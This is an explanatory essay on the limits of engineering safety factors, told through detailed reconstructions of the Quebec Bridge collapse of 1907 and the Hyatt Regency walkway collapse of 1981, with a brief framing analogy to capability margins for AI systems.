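# Structural failures that safety factors did not cover, and what they imply for AI capability margins

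## What a safety factor covers and what it leaves out

A safety factor measures a structure's reserve of strength against one specified type of failure. It is the load that designers calculate the structure can withstand before failing in that way, divided by the load they expect it to carry. By its designers' calculations, a bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest load they expect. Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) traces the term to W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 manual of applied mechanics. In the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

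Structures with such reserves seldom collapse. Thoft-Christensen (2007) reports in *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* that structural failures killed an average of 14 people a year in the United Kingdom in the early 1970s. Yet some structures have failed because calculations left out or got wrong a load, connection, material or motion. They include the Quebec Bridge, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, some welded ships of the Second World War, the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River and the walkways of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City.

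Some developers of advanced AI systems set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, and keep a margin between a model's measured ability and the threshold. This margin resembles a safety factor, so these structural failures are relevant to AI too. How reassuring the resemblance should be depends on what a safety factor does for a bridge.

### Load, resistance and failure mode

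A load is any force or other action on a structure. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC)'s *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (2016) lists loads from the weight of building materials, from occupants and their possessions, from the environment, and from parts of a building that shift unevenly or have no room to expand. Engineers call the weight of the structure itself the dead load, and the weight of the people, vehicles or goods on it the live load.

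Resistance is the load that a structure, or one part of it, can bear before it fails in a particular way. Each way of failing is called a failure mode, and a single steel bar has a resistance for each one. If the bar is pulled from both ends, it holds until the steel yields, meaning it stretches so far that it no longer springs back. A long, thin bar pushed from both ends will buckle, or bow out sideways, at a much smaller force. Buckling often happens at a stress well below the one that would crush the material.

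For a single mode the safety factor is

n = R / S

where R is the resistance in that mode and S is the load, both in the same units. The engineer who blogs as Dr. Drang gives a simple case. In Dr. Drang (2025), in *Factors of safety*, a steel wire rope one inch thick has a strength of 103,400 pounds and holds up a weight of 20,000 pounds, which makes n a little over 5. A rope under a hanging weight has basically one way to fail, so one factor describes it. A horizontal beam is already more complicated. It can bend for good, it can roll over sideways, a thin part of it can buckle while the rest stays straight, and the bolts or welds that hold it can give way. Each of these modes has a factor of its own.

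Modern codes usually split the factor in two, with one part for doubt about the load and another for doubt about the strength. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, write the simplest version of the rule as

S × γ_S ≤ R / γ_R

where γ_S and γ_R are numbers of 1 or more. Rearranged, the rule requires R/S to be at least γ_S × γ_R, so it is the same ratio in two pieces. American practice, as Dr. Drang describes it, typically multiplies live loads by 1.6 and dead loads by 1.2, because people know the weight of a building better than the weight of what its tenants will put in it. The basic multiplier on the bending strength of steel is 0.90. A beam that bends under live load alone therefore needs a ratio of about 1.78 (1.6 divided by 0.9).

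Neither R nor S is a single number. Steel varies from batch to batch and crowds vary from day to day, so designers commonly put a deliberately low value of R and a deliberately high value of S into the formula. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* concludes that the true safety factor is a spread of possible ratios, and that any one figure only marks where the spread lies. That is correct and matters for the choice of n, but it concerns the precision of a calculated ratio, while the problems discussed below come from ratios that nobody has calculated.

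### The smallest ratio decides

A structure fails in whichever mode gives way first. If the modes in which it can actually fail carry the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, its true margin is

n_true = the smallest of R₁/S₁, R₂/S₂, R₃/S₃, …

and the list runs over every mode that physics allows, whether or not an engineer wrote it down. The margin in the design documents is the smallest ratio over a shorter list. Taking items off a list can leave its smallest member where it was or raise it, and can never lower it. So even if every calculated ratio is exactly right, the documented margin is an upper limit on the true one, and a forgotten mode can only make a structure look safer than it is.

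Suppose a steel rod holds up one end of a platform and is expected to carry 100 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes. The designer calculates that the rod will yield at 200 kilonewtons and records a safety factor of 2. But nobody calculates the strength of the connection between the rod and the platform, which would tear at 90 kilonewtons, a ratio of 0.9. The true margin is the smaller of the two ratios, 0.9, so the platform would fall before reaching its expected load.

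Suppose the designer is more cautious and chooses a rod that yields at 300 kilonewtons, 50% more than before. The recorded factor rises to 3, which makes the structure look safer. But the connection still tears at 90 kilonewtons, so the owner has paid for a stronger rod without raising the collapse load. If the connection is at the top, it also has to carry the thicker rod's extra weight, which makes the structure slightly less safe than before.

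If the connection had torn at 130 kilonewtons instead, the platform would have stood, perhaps for decades, with a true margin of 1.3 and a recorded margin of 2, and nobody would have found out. Thoft-Christensen remarks that engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a finished structure and that, because most structures do not collapse, their real reserves of strength generally remain unknown. If a structure has stood for a long time, its smallest ratio of strength to load has stayed above 1 under the loads so far, but its survival gives little information about which failure mode has that ratio.

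Codes try to cover every way a structure can fail. A draft of the 2022 American steel standard, from AISC, forbids a design to exceed any applicable limit state under any applicable combination of loads. A limit state is a condition in which a structure, or part of it, becomes unfit for service. The rule is broad, but someone has to decide which limit states apply. Leaving out a failure mode can also be sound. Dr. Drang points out that codes let designers skip certain modes when a part's dimensions meet set criteria, because the code writers have already done the calculation and ruled those modes out. This is safe as long as the new structure resembles the ones the code writers had in mind.

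### What a factor is meant to compensate for

Hansson, a philosopher of technology in Stockholm, gives five sources of failure for which, on standard accounts of structural mechanics, safety factors are meant to compensate:

1. loads higher than the designers foresaw;
2. material worse than they foresaw;
3. an imperfect theory of the failure mechanism;
4. failure mechanisms that may be unknown;
5. human error, for instance in the design.

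Hansson's encyclopaedia entry *Safety Factors* sorts the five sources of failure into two groups. Higher loads and worse material fall under variability, because steel and traffic differ from case to case, and engineers could learn by how much with enough measurement. Imperfect theory, unknown mechanisms and human error fall under uncertainty, which covers the limits of what people know, including the chance that their models are wrong.

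Decision theory distinguishes between risk and uncertainty. In a decision under risk, the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as at a roulette table, while under uncertainty they are unknown or known too roughly to use. Hansson also applies "uncertainty" to cases where even the possible outcomes are unknown. He adds that pure risk hardly exists outside textbooks, and that engineers who treat a problem as one of risk have simplified it. Variability also becomes uncertainty at the extremes. Two probability curves may fit a material's test data equally well in the middle but differ enormously in the far tail, where the rare weak specimen lies.

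The remaining three sources are harder to allow for. A designer who knows how much the strength of steel varies can choose a factor to match, but there is no comparable procedure for the chance that the calculation itself is wrong. Hansson observes that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility of its own error. He takes this as an argument for safety factors, since a crude reserve doesn't require a probability. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) go further and call safety factors indispensable for dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

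If that is right, safety factors are meant to give some protection against the unforeseen, including unknown mechanisms and human error. But this doesn't show that they succeed, and other accounts of what they cover are more limited. The 2016 AISC steel standard defines the safety factor as accounting for departures of strength and load from their nominal values, uncertainties in the analysis that turns a load into forces within the structure, and the manner and consequences of failure. The definition does not include unknown mechanisms or human error. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing as European codes came to rely more heavily on split factors, thought that too much emphasis on these factors disguised the real risk of failure, which they believed was gross error, a fundamental mistake in design or construction.

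Hansson's own account also contains a tension. He writes that a factor typically protects against one mechanism, so a part may need one factor against permanent bending and another against fatigue (the slow growth of cracks under repeated loading). *Safety Factors* accordingly advises engineers to apply factors to every mechanism that can occur. But engineers cannot apply a factor to a mechanism they have not thought of, so if factors help against unknown mechanisms, they must do so indirectly, through extra material added for another reason.

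### Three ways to miss a failure

Whether a safety factor helps indirectly depends on which of three errors the calculation contains: the load is wrong, the strength rule does not hold for the case, or the analysis omits the failure mode.

A wrong load enters the formula through S. Thoft-Christensen gives everyday examples, such as a designer who overlooks the pressure of ground water, or a house that becomes a public library without anyone checking whether the floors can hold the books. A wrong strength rule enters through R. Every formula for strength simplifies, and he measures the result by dividing the actual strength by the strength that the formula predicts. If the answer is 0.8, the structure has four fifths of the strength on paper. In both cases the mode is on the designer's list, and the ratio that the structure really has is

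n_true = n × (expected load / actual load) × (actual strength / predicted strength)

as long as no other mode has a lower ratio. Here a safety factor does real work, and it does not matter whether the discrepancy came from bad luck, bad theory or a slip of the pen. Take a factor of 2, a load half as large again as the designer expected, and a strength rule with a result of 0.8. The true ratio is 2 × 0.67 × 0.8, or about 1.07. The structure stands, barely.

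Hansson rightly counts human error among the things a safety factor can compensate for, provided that the error acts through a failure mode somebody calculated and stays smaller than the factor. Thoft-Christensen gives a deliberately simple example in which a builder uses a weaker grade of steel than the drawings specify. With the right steel, the average strength is 1.65 times the average load, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 770. With the wrong steel, the ratio drops to about 1.2 and the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 6. He warns against taking the figures seriously, but the size of the increase shows how badly a mistake can upset a probability calculated without it. Even so, the reserve absorbs the mistake in five cases out of six. The condition that the error stay smaller than the factor is easy to forget, and it may not hold when engineers test a rule on small parts and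 then apply it to very large ones, because the rule may then be wrong by any amount.

If a failure mode is missing from the design documents, they contain no R or S for it, so there is no ratio for a safety factor to enlarge. The connection in the hanger example is one such case. Thoft-Christensen separates failures in modes the designers had designed against from failures in modes they had not, and attributes the second kind to ignorance across the whole profession, or to ignorance or oversight by particular engineers. Fatigue and brittle fracture, in which a crack runs through metal with little or no stretching beforehand, were once unknown to everybody. Engineers have long known that a slender beam needs bracing against rolling sideways, but designers still overlook it.

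The line between a bad strength rule and a missing failure mode is not sharp. Someone who predicts a steel plate's strength from yielding, when the plate will in fact crack, has used a rule that does not hold and has also left cracking out of the analysis. Dr. Drang attributes the Tacoma Narrows collapse to engineers who did not understand the load and the broken Liberty ships to engineers who did not understand a certain type of strength, and he describes both as previously unknown modes taking over. The term "unmodeled failure mode" therefore covers any mode that the design analysis omitted or represented by a rule that did not hold for the case.

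A larger safety factor elsewhere in a structure protects against a failure mode that nobody checked only by accident. Doubling the thickness of a whole member, including its ends, may strengthen an unchecked connection, but thickening only the rod between the ends would not. If the forgotten mode depends on the structure's weight or shape, adding steel could make failure more or less likely. Finding out whether spare strength has ever covered an unforeseen fault therefore requires looking at where real structures had extra material, because the formula does not include that information.

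## The Quebec Bridge: an outdated weight and an untested column design

On 29 August 1907 the southern half of the Quebec Bridge, still under construction, fell into the St. Lawrence River and killed 75 workers. Its designers had underestimated the weight of the bridge and overestimated the strength of its largest columns. Both errors affected the same piece of steel, so the records make it possible to estimate how much of the safety margin each one used up.

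The Quebec Bridge and Railway Company owned the project. The Phoenix Bridge Company of Pennsylvania designed and built the steelwork under its designing engineer, Peter Szlapka. Theodore Cooper, a consulting engineer in New York, approved the designs for the owner. The Canadian government appointed a Royal Commission of three engineers to investigate the collapse, and most later accounts are based on its *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908). The government also hired the consulting engineer C. C. Schneider to check the design. His calculations appear in the same volume as the commission's *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908).

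### How the bridge carried its weight

A cantilever is a beam fixed at one end and free at the other, like a diving board. Each main pier at Quebec was to support two of them, one reaching 562.5 feet over the river and the other 500 feet back towards the shore. A simple span of 675 feet would hang between the tips of the two river arms. The distance between the piers would be 1,800 feet, the longest cantilever span in the world. According to UNC Charlotte, the shoreward arms and the anchorages at their ends counterbalance the weight over the river, which is why engineers call these arms anchor arms.

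Each arm was a truss, a framework of two long members, the upper and lower chords, joined by posts and diagonals. Weight at the outer end of an arm tends to swing it down about its pier. The upper chord resists by pulling back, which puts it in tension, and the lower chord resists by pushing against the pier, which puts it in compression. The anchorage, which holds down the shore end of the anchor arm, puts that arm's chords under the same kinds of force. By Schneider's figures for the day of the collapse, the compression increased along the anchor arm's lower chord from 3.9 million pounds at the shore end to 13.1 million in a section close to the pier. Engineers labelled this section A9L on the left side of the bridge and A9R on the right.

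The builders worked outwards from the pier without supports in the river. Every new piece of steel hung further out than the last and increased the thrust in chord A9L, so it came under heavy load long before any train could cross.

### The weight that nobody revised

The designer of a very long bridge has to guess its weight before designing it, because most of the load the steel carries is the bridge's own weight. The designer then sizes the members, works out their weight from the drawings, corrects the guess, and repeats the calculation.

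Phoenix had bid for the job in 1899 with a plan for a 1,600-foot span, but in May 1900 Cooper recommended 1,800 feet. The longer span would put the piers in shallower water nearer the shore, where crews could build them at least a year sooner and with less danger from ice. He expected the shorter schedule to help raise money. Detailed design of the main span didn't begin until 1903, when a government guarantee was expected. Everyone then hurried, and in March 1904 Phoenix's chief engineer told Szlapka to push all work "with the utmost despatch".

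According to Griggs, in *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*, Szlapka designed the anchor arm without increasing the assumed weights of the cantilever arm and suspended span for the longer bridge. Cooper checked the loads by asking Szlapka whether his staff had estimated them carefully, then added them up and found that they covered the estimated weight of the structure. The detailed drawings did not exist yet, so this check only compared one estimate with another.

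The drawings of the anchor arm were nearly complete by early 1905, before construction began at the site. The Royal Commission concluded that anyone could then have calculated the arm's weight to within one or two percent, and found no evidence that anyone did. The specification required the calculations to use a dead load at least equal to the actual weight of the finished bridge. Engineers were relaxed about this clause on ordinary spans because they could estimate the weight closely from experience, but nobody had experience with a bridge like this one.

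Cooper learned of the error from an inspector's report in February 1906. By then the workshops had finished the whole anchor arm and part of it was standing. He estimated that the extra weight would raise the stresses by 7 to 10 percent (Griggs quotes him as writing "about 7 percent"). He judged that this was not fatal and let the work continue.

Published accounts disagree about the size of the error. Some give an assumed weight of 276 meganewtons and an actual weight of 325, an excess of about 18 percent. Brady, in *The Quebec Bridge Collapse*, puts the excess at 10 percent. The commission's report contains four weights for the steel:

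| Stage | Million pounds | Meganewtons |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix's bid for the 1,600-foot span, 1899 | 51.4 | 229 |
| Szlapka's estimate, April 1904 | 62.7 | 279 |
| Calculated from the finished drawings | 73.3 | 326 |
| Actual weight | 74.1 | 330 |

The bridge weighed 18 percent more than Szlapka estimated, at 73 million pounds (325 meganewtons) instead of 62 million (276 meganewtons). The 10 percent figure probably began as a figure for stress, because the commissioners wrote that the error raised the calculated stresses by nearly 10 percent. Stress rises less than weight because trains, snow and wind contribute to it too. Dead load caused roughly two thirds of the stress in the main members, so 18 percent more weight would mean about 12 percent more stress, which suggests that Cooper's 7 percent was too low. The commission also mentions an overrun of nearly 45 percent, but this compares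 the actual bridge with the bid for the shorter one.

### Stresses beyond earlier practice

Stress is force divided by the area of steel that carries it. Cooper allowed about 21,000 pounds per square inch in the main members under ordinary loads, and 24,000 under extreme loads that he thought would never occur, which included trains 50 percent heavier. Griggs gives the usual limit at the time as 16,000. The Forth Bridge in Scotland, the only existing bridge with a comparable span, had working stresses of up to 17,000 in compression, and its compression members were made of steel about 25 percent stronger than Quebec's.

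Cooper raised the permitted stress because on a very long span, where each ton of steel needs more steel to hold it up, even a modest rise saves a great deal of weight. The commissioners agreed that a bridge of this size justified the highest safe stress, but they doubted that anyone knew what that was. Cooper seems to have assumed that the steel's elastic limit, the highest stress from which it would spring back, was 32,000 pounds per square inch. From the test records, the commissioners thought the limit for the plates in the compression chords might be little more than 27,000.

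Schneider reached a similar figure by a different method. He accepted 32,000 for solid steel but subtracted the rivet holes, which left about 86 percent of the metal in some lower chords and reduced the limit to 27,500. He then allowed 3,000 for the bending that occurs in any truss as it sags. Added to Cooper's 24,000, this gives 27,000, only 500 below the limit.

Designers of the time commonly allowed the same stress in compression as in tension, although columns fail at lower stresses than bars in tension. The practice had been completely successful, and the Royal Commission suggested this was because ordinary bridges seldom loaded their steel to much more than half its elastic limit. That unused reserve had hidden the rule's weakness, and Cooper's higher stresses removed much of the reserve.

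### Four ribs that had to act as one

A perfectly straight column with its load exactly on the centre line would fail only when the material crushed. No real column is perfect, and any small bend gives the load some leverage with which to bend the column further. For a slender column with ends free to turn, the stress at which it buckles is

k = π²E(r/l)²

where E is the stiffness of the material, l is the length of the column, and r, the radius of gyration, measures how far the material lies from the centre line. The strength of the steel does not appear in the formula. Schneider pointed out that a slender column made of a nickel steel about 50 percent stronger than ordinary steel could safely carry only about 4 percent more load. In short, thick columns, strength matters again, and the buckling stress approaches the stress at which the steel yields.

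The chord section A9L was 57 feet long and had four upright ribs, set side by side with gaps between them. Each rib was 54 inches deep and made of four plates riveted together, with a combined thickness of about 3¾ inches. If the four ribs acted together, the chord was 67.5 inches wide and counted as a thick column. Judging by tests of other full-sized columns, the commissioners thought it unsafe to expect more than 32,000 pounds per square inch from such a chord. But by the formula, a single rib with no sideways support along its 57 feet would buckle at about 750 pounds per square inch.

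The chord therefore depended on what held its ribs together, which at Quebec was mainly latticing, a zigzag of light steel bars riveted across the top and bottom edges of the ribs. In a perfect column the lattice would carry no load, since each rib would carry its own share. When a real column bends, however, neighbouring ribs try to slide lengthwise past each other, like the pages of a bent book, and the lattice has to prevent this. If the bars or their rivets give way, the chord acts as four thin columns instead of one thick one.

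Schneider derived a formula for the sideways force that a lattice should be able to resist:

S = 8c × ar/d

Here a is the area of steel in the column, d is its width, and c is the rate at which the strength of columns falls as they become more slender. The formula doesn't include the column's length or load. The lattice has to match the column it holds together, so an engineer can check it from the drawings without knowing what the bridge weighs. For A9L, Schneider found that each diagonal between an outer and an inner rib needed 3.4 square inches of effective steel and 8 rivets at its connection, but the actual diagonals had 1.1 square inches and 2 rivets. He concluded that parts of the lattice must have been overloaded even under conservative loads.

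Szlapka had little guidance on latticing. The specification's clauses were based on small bridges, and his design broke none of them. Engineers sized latticing by rules of thumb, and A9L, with 781 square inches of steel, had the same latticing as a chord near the shore with 301 square inches. The designers had considered buckling of the chord as a whole, but their calculation assumed that the ribs would act together. The failure mode was unmodeled in the sense that nobody had shown this lattice could make them do so.

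Phoenix tested about seventy full-sized eyebars, the long flat bars that carried the tension in the upper chords, but the designers did not test their theory of the compression chords. Lam (2024), in *On Cold Iron by Dan Levert*, notes that they had no machine that could test chords that large, but they could have tested a smaller model. After the collapse, the company tested one at one-third scale and reproduced the failure.

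### August 1907

The chords began to bend visibly in the summer of 1907. ENR, an engineering trade magazine, dates the first reports to June. Early in August Norman McLure, Cooper's representative at the site, reported that plates in the lower chord near the pier were bending. Cooper later testified that he began to feel uneasy on 8 August. For nearly three weeks McLure, Cooper, Szlapka and Phoenix's chief engineer argued by letter, telegram and telephone about what the bends meant. Several of them believed the plates were already bent when they left the workshop.

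There was some basis for this, since some chords did have wavy ribs from the start, and in 1905 workers had bent A9L by dropping it in the storage yard, then repaired it. But McLure had measured one of A9L's ribs at ¾ inch out of line and, little more than a week later, at 2¼ inches. An old bend is fairly harmless unless it grows, which is a sign of approaching failure. In Schneider's formula for a column with a small initial bend, the extra deflection equals the initial bend at half the buckling load and is nine times the initial bend at 90 percent of the buckling load.

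Some workers were worried enough to stay away. On 27 August a foreman stopped work, then changed his mind and let it resume. McLure took a train to New York to see Cooper in person and arrived on the morning of 29 August. At 12:16 that afternoon a telegram went out from New York to Phoenix's offices in Pennsylvania with an instruction to stop work. It arrived about an hour later, but the men stayed on the bridge. At about half past five A9L buckled, A9R followed at once, and the whole southern half came down. Eleven of the men on it survived. The wind was light, and the designers should have expected the load at that stage of the work.

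The Royal Commission found that nothing could have saved the bridge after 27 August, because bracing it or taking it down would have put too many lives at risk. But better judgment might have saved the men. Griggs observes that accepting what the bends meant would have forced the engineers to admit a serious design error that nobody could correct.

*Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* agrees with the commission that the latticing was the main cause. Engineers at the company that built the replacement bridge believed that the buckling began at the joints where sections of the lower chord met end to end. The builders had trouble bringing these joints into full contact during construction, and the engineers thought that too little steel there carried too much pressure. The two explanations are compatible, since pressure on one edge of a column makes it bend, which increases the force the lattice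 must resist.

### What each error cost

The commissioners held that the weak chords brought the bridge down and that the error in the dead load only hastened the disaster. But they also held that the dead-load error alone was serious enough to require condemning the bridge, even if the chords had been sound. Schneider's figures for A9L show how both findings can be true.

Cooper's specification permitted a stress of 21,200 pounds per square inch in this chord under the weight of the bridge, its trains and some snow. With the actual weight, the stress in the finished bridge would have been 24,000. On 29 August, with the bridge unfinished and no trains on it, the stress was 16,800, and the chord failed. Suppose that Szlapka sized the chord to just meet the limit, and take the commissioners' 32,000 as the strength it should have had. The true ratio of strength to load in service, found by correcting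 the nominal factor first for load and then for strength, was

(32,000 / 21,200) × (21,200 / 24,000) × (16,800 / 32,000) = 1.51 × 0.88 × 0.53 = 0.70

The nominal safety factor was thus about 1.5. The weight error reduced it by about an eighth, and the ribs' failure to act together reduced it by nearly half.

If the lattice had been sound but the weight still wrong, the ratio would have been about 1.33, and the bridge would probably have stood. But under Cooper's extreme loading, the stress in A9L would have reached 29,700, beyond the point at which Schneider expected the steel to bend permanently, so no responsible engineer would have opened it to trains. If the weight had been right, the ratio with the lattice actually used would have been about 0.8. The chord would have survived 29 August but failed later, during construction or under traffic, perhaps with a train on the bridge.

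Even if Szlapka had known the true weight and multiplied it by 1.2, the usual American dead-load factor today, the bridge would probably still have collapsed. With Cooper's permitted stresses unchanged, the ratio would have risen only to about 0.9, assuming the chord's strength grew in proportion to its steel. The commissioners wanted no compression member in a great public structure to carry more than half its ultimate strength. For A9L, that rule would have required about 50 percent more steel and raised the ratio to about 1.05, before counting the weight of the extra steel, which could easily have erased that small margin.

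Even these figures are generous, because they assume that the designers would have enlarged the lattice along with the chord. They had used the same latticing for chords of 301 and 781 square inches, so they might well have thickened the ribs without enlarging the lattice bars. A larger factor on the dead load would have corrected the error in that load, but it would have helped the lattice only by reducing the stress in the ribs.

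### Two engineers or a whole organisation

The commission attributed the failure directly to errors of judgment by Szlapka and Cooper. It said the errors did not come from neglect, a wish to save money or a lack of common professional knowledge. The problem was among the hardest of the day, and the two men's ability "proved to be insufficient for the task".

In finding (n), the commissioners held that engineers did not yet know enough about steel columns to design a bridge of this size economically. Engineers could build one that was unquestionably safe, but they would have to use considerably more metal than they would need with better knowledge. This is an argument for using extra strength to cover ignorance, much like Hansson's. But engineers must know which parts they are ignorant about, and the commissioners also found that nobody involved in the general design fully appreciated how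 inadequate the data were.

Schneider rejected published claims that no scientific method existed for sizing latticing, and offered his own formula, which he said agreed well with existing bridges of ordinary size. But he published it after the collapse, and he too wanted more tests on large columns. The commissioners had compared the available formulas and found none that the profession generally accepted. This dispute matters less for Quebec because a test would have exposed the weakness whichever side was right. The Royal Commission's main criticism of the designers was that they had the means to test their theories but did not do so.

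In *Fixing the Blame* (2004), the historian Eda Kranakis objects to the commission's focus on two men. Kranakis argues that the flawed chords, the underestimated weight and the unprecedented stresses all grew out of how the project was organised, and that the weight estimate in particular was not an accidental oversight. Much of the evidence for this view is in the commission's own appendices. Phoenix kept no running record of calculated weights to check the assumed ones against. The owner's chief engineer had no experience of large bridges, and the government's approval of the drawings was a formality. That left Cooper as the only real check on Szlapka. According to *Quebec Bridge, part 2* (Griggs, 2016), Cooper testified that when he could not study matters as carefully as he should have, he relied partly on his faith in Szlapka. He also blamed poor health and a fee too small to pay for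 a proper staff.

Kranakis has the stronger case on the weight. Somebody could have corrected it in early 1905 by adding up the weights in the drawings, which required no new knowledge, but nobody on the project had that task. The latticing is harder to explain by organisation alone. An independent reviewer would have had the same small-bridge rules and untested formulas as Szlapka, and would have caught the error only by asking for a test.

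## The Hyatt Regency walkways: a changed connection that nobody calculated

The engineers at Quebec had no tested rule for the strength of the part that failed, but a few lines of arithmetic would have exposed the danger at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, where a late design change had doubled the load on a connection. On 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, two walkways above its lobby fell onto a crowd at a dance. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) gives a toll of 113 dead and 186 injured. Later accounts, including the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988), put the deaths at 114.

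### A nut under a hollow beam

Three walkways, each about 120 feet long, crossed the lobby at the second, third and fourth floors. The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one, and the third-floor walkway hung to one side on its own rods. Each walkway had four spans, with a cross-beam at each of the three joints between them. A steel rod 1¼ inches thick held up each end of each cross-beam, so six rods ran from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway.

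The steel fabricator made each cross-beam from two channels, which are steel bars with a C-shaped cross-section, by placing their open sides face to face and welding the edges. This formed a hollow box beam with a welded seam along the middle of its top and another along the middle of its bottom. The stiff parts of such a beam are its upright sides, called webs. The holes for the rods went through the seams, midway between the webs, and a nut and washer on the rod pressed up against the bottom of the beam.

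This arrangement can fail if the nut pulls up through the beam. According to *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (Bernhardt, 2016), this happened when the beam's bottom seam split, leaving each half of the underside attached only to its own web. The two halves folded upwards, and the nut slipped between them, struck the top of the box and went through that too.

Engineers usually prevent this by putting a plate under the beam to spread the force to the webs, or by adding stiffeners, but the drawings showed neither. The American steel specification had rules for concentrated loads, but only for those acting in line with a web. The industry's manual of standard connections contained nothing like this one. The National Bureau of Standards concluded that nobody could be reasonably certain of the connection's strength without test data or a proven method of analysis.

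### One rod or two

In the original design, each rod ran unbroken from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam, with a nut under each beam. The fabricator asked to use two shorter rods instead. One would run from the roof to the fourth-floor beam. The other would start at the fourth-floor beam, 4 inches further in, and hold up the second-floor beam. *Engineering Ethics* (2011), a training course, says the fabricator asked because long rods were hard to get and because it would have had to thread their whole length to get a nut into place under the fourth-floor beam.

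Engineers find the force on a part by imagining it cut free from its surroundings and setting the upward forces on it equal to the downward forces. Let W be the load that one walkway places on one end of one cross-beam. We ignore the weight of the rods.

With one continuous rod, the nut under the second-floor beam pushes up with force W, so the rod between the floors carries W. At the fourth floor, another nut pushes up on another beam with force W, and the rod above carries both loads:

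- force in the upper rod = 2W
- force between the fourth-floor nut and its beam = 2W − W = W

With two rods, the lower rod hangs from the fourth-floor beam and pulls it down with force W. The fourth-floor walkway adds its own W, and the only thing holding up that end of the beam is the nut on the upper rod:

- force in the upper rod = 2W
- force between the fourth-floor nut and its beam = W + W = 2W

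The change was like two people hanging from a rope, with the lower one letting go and holding the upper one's ankles instead. The rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's grip now has to support two people.

The difference is easy to miss on a drawing. Linda Hall Library's *Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* describes a first impression that the two-rod version was the better design.

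### What the connection could carry

The building code required the walkways to support a crowd weighing 100 pounds per square foot. Including the walkways' own weight, the design load on each fourth-floor connection was 40.7 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). The lowest safety factor for any part of the connection was 1.67, so a connection that met the code should have held at least 68 kips.

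To find out what it actually held, the investigators built 60 replicas of the last 22 inches of a box beam and seven replicas of a whole beam. In most tests they first loaded the upper rod with the fourth-floor walkway's own weight, then increased the load until the nut broke through. They varied the welds, nuts and washers because they did not yet know exactly what the fabricator had used. The method of welding made little difference, but the amount of weld mattered. For replicas with hardened washers like those in the hotel, the average result followed the line

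C = 13.18 + 0.0391A

where C is the capacity in kips and A is the area of weld, in square millimetres, between the outer rod hole and the end of the beam. The six fourth-floor connections had weld areas of about 130 to 160, which gave them estimated capacities of 18.2 to 19.3 kips and an average of 18.6. Better welding could not have rescued the design. If the line holds that far, doubling the weld area would have added only about 5 kips.

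The investigators also tested a beam from the third-floor walkway, which had not fallen. The beam first failed at about 19.4 kips, and they then cut it into four short pieces and tested those. Three tests used the hotel's own beam, nuts and washers. Two of the three results were at or just above the top of the range expected from the replicas, perhaps because the hotel's channels were slightly heavier. The estimate of 18.6 kips may therefore be a little low, but the difference is far too small to matter against 68 kips. In an appendix, Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982) reported that the steel and welds in the replicas and the hotel's beams were comparable and normal.

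The walkways' own weight put roughly 18 to 19 kips on each fourth-floor connection, about as much as it could hold. In replicas of the weaker type, the weld between the two rod holes began to crack at 5 to 7.5 kips, and the webs visibly bent at 10 to 12. The real connections had therefore probably cracked and bent before any guest walked on them. Consistent with this, the investigators found signs of older cracks in welds from the fallen walkway, and some beam ends in the surviving third-floor walkway had begun to deform in the same way. Plasterboard required by the city for fire protection covered the steel.

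A television crew had filmed part of the lobby minutes before the collapse. From the tape, investigators estimated that at most 63 people were on the two walkways. At the most heavily loaded connection, they added 2.5 kips to a dead load of 18.9 kips, for a total of 21.4 kips. This total was 53 percent of the design load and 31 percent of the strength the code implied.

Dancing did not explain the collapse. The band played at about 1.1 beats per second, but the walkways naturally vibrated up and down at about 7 cycles per second or faster, too fast for the beat to build up a large motion. Someone landing hard on their heels would have added only about 1 percent to the force in a rod.

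The bent rods and beams suggest that the connection at the east end of the middle beam failed first, although another connection had a higher estimated load. Small differences in welds and loads may have determined which connection failed first, but the others had no spare strength to carry its load.

### Approval without a calculation

According to STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, Jack Gillum was the engineer of record and Daniel Duncan managed the project day to day. Their firm worked on a "fast track" schedule, in which construction started before the design was complete. Bernhardt bases his account of what followed on Gregory Luth's *Chronology and Context of the Hyatt Regency Collapse* (2000), which includes facts that the lawsuits had kept from the public.

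Engineers in Kansas City customarily left fabricators to design typical steel connections. This connection was not typical, and the engineers' sketch of it gave no loads. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2011), nobody told the fabricator that the engineers expected it to design the connection, so it treated the sketch as a finished design. The engineer and the senior designer who had started the project left their firm early on. The fabricator passed its half-finished shop drawings (the detailed drawings for making the steel parts) to an outside firm, which also assumed that somebody had designed the connection.

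The fabricator requested the change to two rods by telephone. According to ASCE, the project engineer did a few calculations during the call and said the change was structurally acceptable. He asked for a written request, but the fabricator never sent one. Nobody has established what those calculations covered. The National Bureau of Standards asked for the design calculations and any change orders, but the mayor's office could not obtain them. If the engineer checked only the force in the upper rod, he would have found no difference, because that force is 2W in both versions.

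The shop drawings, dated January and February 1979, clearly showed the two rods, and the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped them as reviewed. A technician at the engineering firm asked about the grade of steel in the rods, and the project manager answered from memory. When some connections in the lobby roof failed during construction, the firm checked the roof design and somebody raised the question about the rods again, but nobody followed it up. Neither question was about the beam that the rods passed through.

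Site inspection probably would not have caught the error, because the workers had built what the shop drawings showed. The city's surviving review notes on the walkway steel are about fire, and they led to the addition of plasterboard. The plasterboard weighed about 2,300 pounds per span and added about 2.3 kips to each fourth-floor connection, almost as much as the crowd added to the most heavily loaded one on the night of the collapse.

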